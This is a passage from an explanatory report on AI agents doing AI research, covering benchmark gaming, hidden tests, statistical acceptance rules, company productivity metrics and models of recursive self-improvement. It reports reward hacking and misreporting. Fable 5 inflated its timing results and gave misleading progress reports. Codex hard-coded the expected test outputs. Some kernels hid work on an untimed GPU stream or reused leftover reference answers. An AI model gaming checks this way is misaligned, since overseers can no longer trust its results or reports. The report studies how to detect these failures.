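The researchers audited Fable 5's changes and removed those that only affected the measurement. They counted preparation time for every program, averaged results over many machines of the same type, and ran the corrected program 200 times.

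| What the time includes | Seconds | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier record | 1.978 | – |
| Fable 5's program, with preparation | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| The same, without preparation | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| The same, without preparation and on fast machines | 1.726 | 12.7% |

If the researchers had accepted the lowest time, about 40% of the claimed gain would have been false.

The search for fast machines exploited the same effect that inflates the best of 100 noisy scores. The timing program averaged all runs of identical code to limit the effect of luck. But in one run, Fable 5 submitted copies that differed only trivially, so each got a separate average. It called them "risk-free lottery tickets". Averaging therefore protects against luck only if the agent can't control what counts as a new candidate.

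Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, which suggests it distinguished them from gains due to fast machines and pauses. However, it treated preparing the data outside the timed period as fair. Some of the gaming began after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving. Clearer rules and permission to stop might have prevented some of the gaming.

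Fable 5's reports were also unreliable. One listed features that were already in the starting program as results of the run, and measured progress from a 12-second baseline that appeared nowhere else in the record.

A weak baseline can also create a false gain. The researchers later gave Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 an older program whose training schedule had been lengthened to make it reach 94% reliably. Both models improved the program by about 23%, mostly by shortening the schedule.

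### Why a fast kernel may not speed up training

A kernel can be faster in an accurate test and still make little difference to training. The Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took about a twentieth of the training time, so doubling its speed would have shortened training by only about 2.5%. A faster kernel can even slow training down, for example, if it saves 5 milliseconds but needs its data in a different order, and rearranging the data takes 6. A kernel may also work well only for the input sizes in the test, or leave out calculations that training needs.

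In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up kernels on 43 tasks. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then tested the kernels in complete training programs. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster in isolation but training did not speed up. The gap between success in isolation and success in training grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps of search to 57.8 after 100. Srikanth and colleagues used the same design to measure AIDE²'s hacking rates.

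Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, but they include failures in which the agent didn't cheat. AIDE²'s rates include such failures too. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the isolated test is misleading and can't be read as a rate of cheating.

Some agents exploit the test. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a kernel that moves its calculation to a stream the timer does not measure, so the timer records only the time needed to start the work. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a kernel that requests memory that still holds the correct answer from the reference program. The kernel can then pass the accuracy check without computing every value.

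*RealisticTritonBench* makes such tricks harder by running kernels inside real AI software, where later calculations use their output thousands of times. This takes longer than an isolated test, so an agent can try fewer ideas with the same budget.

### Hidden tests and clean reruns

Hidden tests catch shortcuts that work only on the tests an agent can see. In SpecBench's main experiment, agents build 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The difference between the two pass rates is the "reward hacking gap".

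In one task, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it used an existing compiler to find the expected output of each visible test and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

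Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

People have to write the hidden tests, and they can leave things out. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, had passed a standard collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

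Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Clean reruns prevent a different set of tricks. The researchers take only the agent's source code and run it in a new environment, as AI4AI-Bench does, so leftover files or an altered timer can't affect the result. The main drawback is the computation required. Running the CIFAR-10 program 200 times takes about six minutes of training, but 200 runs of a 12-hour training program would take 2,400 hours. Someone also has to look for shortcuts in the source code itself, though automatic checks can do part of this work, as on DeltaML-Bench.

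Asking the agent to check its own work takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' kernel experiment, agents that reviewed their search after each apparent improvement had a hacking rate of 59.1%, compared with 78.5% without reviews. On programming-contest problems, the same reviews raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### A statistical rule for accepting changes

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, lets a loop use the same test many times while limiting the risk of accepting any false improvement. The agent can study separate development data without limit, but it learns from the protected test only whether the program accepted one of its candidates and, if so, which one.

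REUSE compares the candidate with the current system on each test task. Let n₊ be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, n₋ the number that only the current system solves, and M = n₊ + n₋. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these M tasks with probability at most one half. REUSE therefore calculates

p-value = P(at least n₊ heads in M fair coin tosses).

If the candidate alone solves 40 tasks and the current system alone solves 20, the p-value is 0.0067. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but REUSE demands stronger evidence. In round t, with K candidates per round and m changes already accepted, each comparison gets an error allowance of

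δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (m + 1)(m + 2) × C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ⁺¹].

Here α is the accepted risk of making any false change in the whole run. C(t − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the earlier rounds led to a change. Together with the powers of K, it gives the number of decision sequences the agent could have seen. Once a sequence is fixed, the next candidates don't depend on the test data, so the coin-toss calculation is valid. Dividing α among all possible sequences keeps the total risk within α, whichever sequence occurs.

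With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the allowance is 0.0016 in the first round. REUSE uses part of it for the p-value and the rest for estimating the size of the gain, so the candidate in the example would fail. By round 10, after two accepted changes, the allowance is about two in a billion.

The table gives results from the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 test examples. Gains are in percentage points, measured on the separate examples, and the last column covers all 30 runs.

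| Rule | Final gain | Changes accepted per run | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE accepted no false changes but improved the program no more than the simple rule did. Its advantage is that a developer can trust each change it accepts, which matters most when a bad change would cause serious harm or be hard to undo.

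REUSE's main drawback is that it misses small improvements. If two systems differ on a tenth of the tasks, the smallest gain it can reliably detect in the first round, by Sun and colleagues' formula, is about 2.7 points with 2,000 tasks and about 5.3 points with 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified. This minimum rises in later rounds. REUSE also withholds the details of failures on the protected test, so developers need a second set of tasks for the agent to learn from. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried it on coding agents. REUSE can't detect reward hacking, since a shortcut that works across the whole test looks like a real improvement.

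### Evaluators that change during the search

Some work, such as writing papers, has no test that a program can run. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluator along with the agent.

The search runs in stages, and within each stage one fixed evaluator scores all the agents. Meanwhile, the system develops new evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers with recorded accept or reject decisions. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on these examples. The program then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, a paper's score could rise merely because the evaluator had changed.

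The system can also correct some shared errors. One AI reviewer, produced by a search that kept its evaluators fixed, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier, since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but it agreed with 80% of the recorded decisions, fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

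In a coding experiment, a search for better agents used an evolving code reviewer alongside ordinary tests. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search without the reviewer. Because executable tests scored both agents, a bias shared by the reviewer and the agent is unlikely to explain the gain.

The evidence that the new system writes better papers is weaker. The two systems had almost the same search cost, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the comparison system's. However, the new system's own search produced one of the four reviewers, and no person reviewed the papers. The strictest reviewer accepted only 2% of the new system's papers and 1% of the comparison system's.

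In mathematics, the best evolved proof writer's apparent advantage over a human-designed system depended on one AI grader. A panel of three AI graders gave the proof writer an average of 4.33 out of 7 and the human-designed system 4.07. The search that produced the proof writer had also used one of these graders. Without that grader's scores, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

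## What AI companies report about their own use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their staff use AI agents to build new models. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures describe real work. But each company decides what to count, keeps most of the records private and uses its own models for some of the scoring. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from voluntary and incomplete releases like these.

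The companies use five main measures, and each leaves out something important.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Lines of new code that a model wrote | Who decided what to write, and whether the code was worth having |
| Speed-up on a set task | How much faster a program runs after a model has rewritten it | The choice of task, and work that a program can't score |
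| Share of work that AI "leads" | Work in which AI does most of the task under supervision | How much sooner the work finishes |
| Agent-workdays | Hours for which agents run, divided by eight | Whether those hours produced anything useful |
| Overall pace | How quickly new models' benchmark scores rise | What caused the rise, and abilities that benchmarks miss |

### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

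The share of code written by AI was lower at other companies, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had put its share at about 30% in April 2025. The article also reported that a study in *Science* found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much more a company produces. Suppose programmers used to write 100 lines of code a day. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but output has not changed. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output has grown fivefold.

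Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing more than before, so much of that 20% probably came from Claude or other programs.

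Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to make them, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of work.

Human review of new code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

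### Faster code and better next steps

Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours of work to reach 4x.

Because the models all start from the same code, the comparison between them is more informative than the size of the speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. Code that experts have already tuned leaves far less room. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

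Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

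Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so these percentages do not mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. For 127 other moments, when the researcher made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence, though with 129 moments each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

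### How Anthropic rates the work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. The most important distinctions are between the top three levels:

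- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI finds the problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys the solution.

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, a researcher tells Claude which logs to read and which settings to test. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude to find and fix the fault, then checks the result. At AL5, Claude would notice the crashes and fix the fault without being asked.

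Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal work records. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

An index with fixed levels can rise steeply after a small change. If Claude had fallen just short of leading each of 25 out of 100 equally important tasks in February, a slight improvement that let it work with a little less direction would have raised the index by 25 points, although researchers might have saved only a few minutes on each task. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore can't be converted into a gain in speed.

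Claude's ratings may also be biased. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. People could estimate the bias by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on how much help the system may receive.

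OpenAI's data show that its agents needed a lot of help even on shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If s is the share of tasks that succeed and i the share of those successes that needed an intervention, then

unaided success rate = s(1 − i).

With i above 0.5, fewer than half of the successes were unaided. For instance, if agents succeeded on 40% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help. But a single short correction counts as an intervention, so many of the assisted tasks may still have saved the researcher hours.

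OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out could make the success rates too high if failures are harder to recognise than successes. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July. Naam's argument against forecasts based on METR's chart relies on data of this kind.

Agents nevertheless do a large amount of work. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

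eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace. Three agents that spend all day on the same failed approach still count as three agent-workdays. By OpenAI's count, agents were also increasingly used for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output.

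Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase. The fall in requests on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support may be more telling. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions. Nobody was trying to improve this number, so it is less open to gaming than a count of code or experiments, but it covers only one kind of work.

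### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

None of these measures shows whether better models are arriving sooner. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible.

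An outside assessment followed in November, after METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

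The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The acceleration is the ratio of two growth rates:

a = (growth per year since October 2025) / (growth per year before).

METR's estimate of a is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable choices in the analysis, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index grew by 15 points a year in the earlier period and 28.5 points a year since, the ratio is 1.9, but with a more typical earlier rate of 20 points, it would be about 1.4.

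METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's estimate is higher than the factor of 1.7 given in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with otherwise unchanged growth, could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

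#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, because the company was describing only the effect of AI, while METR's "about twice" describes the whole acceleration. But the evidence does not rule out that AI has already doubled the pace, since the same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval. METR also calculated from the private August report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less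 than two".

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

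METR's findings contrast with its seven public histories of optimisation, which showed no clear acceleration but leave out whatever companies don't publish. Anthropic's index covers only tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate improvement on other work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make its work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes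 of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

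## When self-improvement is recursive

METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. AI tools may have given the company a one-off speed-up, after which progress continues at the new pace. Or each better model may speed up work on the next one, so that the pace keeps rising. It is hard to tell which is happening from the scores of finished models, because the two cases differ in how the improvements come about.

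### Five claims and the evidence for each

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that papers on recursive self-improvement make, and count how often researchers report the right kind of test for each. They searched a preprint server for papers that used the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract by 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 reported building and evaluating an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursively self-improving. The last column covers these 90 papers and counts tests regardless of their result.

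| Claim | Test it needs | Studies that report the test |
|---|---|---|
| The product is better | Compare the final system with the first on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains accumulate | Test the versions from successive rounds separately | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| Gains repeat | Run the whole loop at least twice from the same start and test each result | 20 of 90 |
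| The improver is better | Run a swap test | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
| Improver gains compound | Repeat the swap test over several generations and check that the advantage grows | Not counted |

The first three claims can be true of a loop whose improver never changes, so only the last two are specific to recursive self-improvement. Gains can also accumulate without compounding, as in ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided the search fell from 39.63% to 21.33%, but its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38.

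An ordinary run can't show that the improver got better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose any improver would raise system A's score by 0.1 and system B's by 0.8. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks 0.7 better, although the two are equally good. A better improver can also look no better, because the system it works on is already close to its best possible score. More runs of the same kind don't solve this problem, but a swap test does by giving both improvers the same system.

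The Darwin Gödel Machine's control, in which the original agent made every edit, has a milder form of this weakness. The two searches were soon editing different agents. Comparing them therefore shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but not how much better a later improver would do than the original when editing the same agent.

Seven of the 26 studies rely on comparisons like this one. Another three gave both improvers the same start without stating that the budgets matched, nine made some other comparison, and three made none. The four full swap tests mostly favour the later improver:

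- **MetaRSI** made two copies of one system. The updated improver raised its copy's score by 7.2 points, and the original improver raised the other by 4.9.
- **Sivia** applied its first and its learned update procedure to the same skill, and the learned one did better.
- **MASS** found an advantage for the later model, but AI judges graded its gains, and its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.
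- **STOP** had mixed results, which depended on the model.

AIDE²'s ignition test, which has the same design, was inconclusive.

The census probably overstates the evidence for better products. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. In this checked sample, 45% of the self-described recursive studies used fully separate test tasks, compared with 60% in the full count. The improver comparisons are more reliable because a person coded all of them separately.

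### How feedback adds up

Suppose an outside improvement raises research productivity by a fraction g, and each gain leads to a further gain k times as large. The total is

g(1 + k + k² + …) = g / (1 − k), if k is below 1.

Suppose each gain is k times the one before it. With a first gain of 10% and k = 0.5, the later gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. With k = 0.9, the total is 100%. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Real systems would not reach infinity, because k would change along the way, but when k is close to 1, a small error in k greatly changes the predicted total.

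Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Unlike Good, they distinguish this from full automation of research. A laboratory without human researchers would still slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than its AI improved.

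### The case for self-sustaining acceleration

The argument needs four premises, and the evidence for them differs greatly in strength.

#### Agents can do the work of AI research

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* counts much of AI research as software engineering, which agents already do well. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that AI research is digital and often has clear measures of success. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

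However, a task that agents can't do may hold up all the others. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56.

Even instant coding would give only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

This calculation is too strict if researchers can move to the remaining tasks, and if extra work of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes both effects. With unlimited AI labour, the greatest possible speed-up in this model is

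(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. With σ = 0, no replacement is possible, and α = 0.4 gives 1.67 again. With the value that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit is about 3.7. There is still a limit, so AI has to keep taking over more kinds of task for acceleration to continue.

More copies of the same agent can't remove this limit. Tadepalli objects to simpler models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The shadow evaluations suggest that more copies may not help with judging what an experiment shows.

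#### Their improvements carry over to successors

A faster kernel, a better optimizer or a cleaned dataset can go straight into the next training run. A kernel that AlphaEvolve found has already shortened Gemini's training. Developers can use better software almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years, so Chan and colleagues expect the fastest feedback to come from software.

Some improvements may need more computing power than the next training run has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for initial training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this gap is due to how the algorithms work, a developer whose compute stopped growing could discover better methods but be unable to benefit fully from them. But the gap may also exist because researchers were looking for methods that suit ever larger runs.

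Improvements can also be too specialised to help for long. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute in training, and agents cut the compute one of them needs to a tenth. The total falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on the same process can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures.

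The loop could continue through gains in narrow abilities alone. If successors get better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work, progress on algorithms could accelerate with much less effect on the wider economy.

#### Successors improve faster

MetaRSI is the clearest positive case from the census. Its updated improver gained almost one and a half times as much as the original from the same starting point. The comparison covers only one update in one kind of system, so it can't show whether another update would widen the advantage.

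Even an AI system that keeps getting better at improving AI needs time to produce each successor. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now last three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this wait by repeatedly post-training the same model or by making training more efficient. Nobody knows how much of the wait these methods can remove.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this delay, the generation time, limits what kind of explosion is possible. Many models describe growth in capability A as

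dA/dt = cAʳ,

where c is a constant. Growth is exponential if r = 1 and slower if r is below 1. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. But if every generation takes six months, only 20 generations can pass in ten years, so A is still finite at the end, however large each step is. Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires generation times that shrink rapidly towards zero.

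Growth could still be extremely fast without a singularity. Under the equation dA/dt = A ln A, capability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Ord's result therefore weakens the case for a literal singularity more than the case for a dangerous acceleration.

#### Difficulty and scarce compute do not cancel the gain

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Economists measure this effect with the return to research, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the return stays above 1, a fully automated research workforce that runs on this software grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

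Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the return from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli's estimate is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In this model, acceleration also requires AI to take over new tasks quickly enough. The return for that is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is better read as a sign that the data are inconclusive than as a forecast.

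The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which may be the strongest reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, since researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

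Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own tasks in coding and mathematics, where programs check the answers, but biology may still depend on slow laboratory work.

More capable AI could also earn money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model. It works more slowly than changes to software, and it requires increasing inputs that the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds fixed.

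### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks the feedback factor into three quantities that researchers could in principle measure:

R = χa / σ.

Here, a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. χ is the share of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. R plays the same role as k in the sum above.

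χ falls when code waits months for a human reviewer, even if the code is excellent. A process with many people in it can still have a high χ if they check and adopt the AI's work quickly.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* stays at 3 while the other two quantities rise. On the capability scale, 0 is today's level and 1 is the limit of the current approach to AI.

| Capability | Share of gain that survives, χ | Rising difficulty, σ | R |
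|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

The feedback becomes self-amplifying for a while and then weakens, because research gets harder faster than the process improves. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another self-amplifying period. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet measured a, χ and σ for a real laboratory.

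Rapid progress is poor evidence that R is above 1. In the basic model, more chips and staff speed up development without changing R, while progress at a laboratory just above the threshold might at first look ordinary. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed of amplification. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research fits into each cycle.

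Laboratories can also speed up each other's progress. Suppose each of two laboratories has an internal R of 0.7 and gets a further 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. An audit of only one laboratory could miss this combined effect.

### Whether present feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. They multiply three quantities:

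k = (return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency).

For the return to research they use 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. For the last quantity they use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Setting k to 1 gives the threshold for the middle quantity:

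1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

A model that scores one point higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain in the Anthropic staff poll were real, each point would correspond to a gain of about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very probably too high, partly because labour is only one input to research.

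The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The table repeats the calculation with the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, and with a smaller gain in productivity.

| Return to research | k if staff are twice as productive | k if staff are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it relies on a survey result that is probably inflated. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reasonably judge that feedback is still too weak, but the margin is uncertain. With k = 0.56, feedback would turn an outside gain of 10% into a total gain of about 23%, so it can add a great deal without sustaining itself.

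The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues also write that recent gains are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues, so this is not an independent estimate.

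### What would change each side's mind

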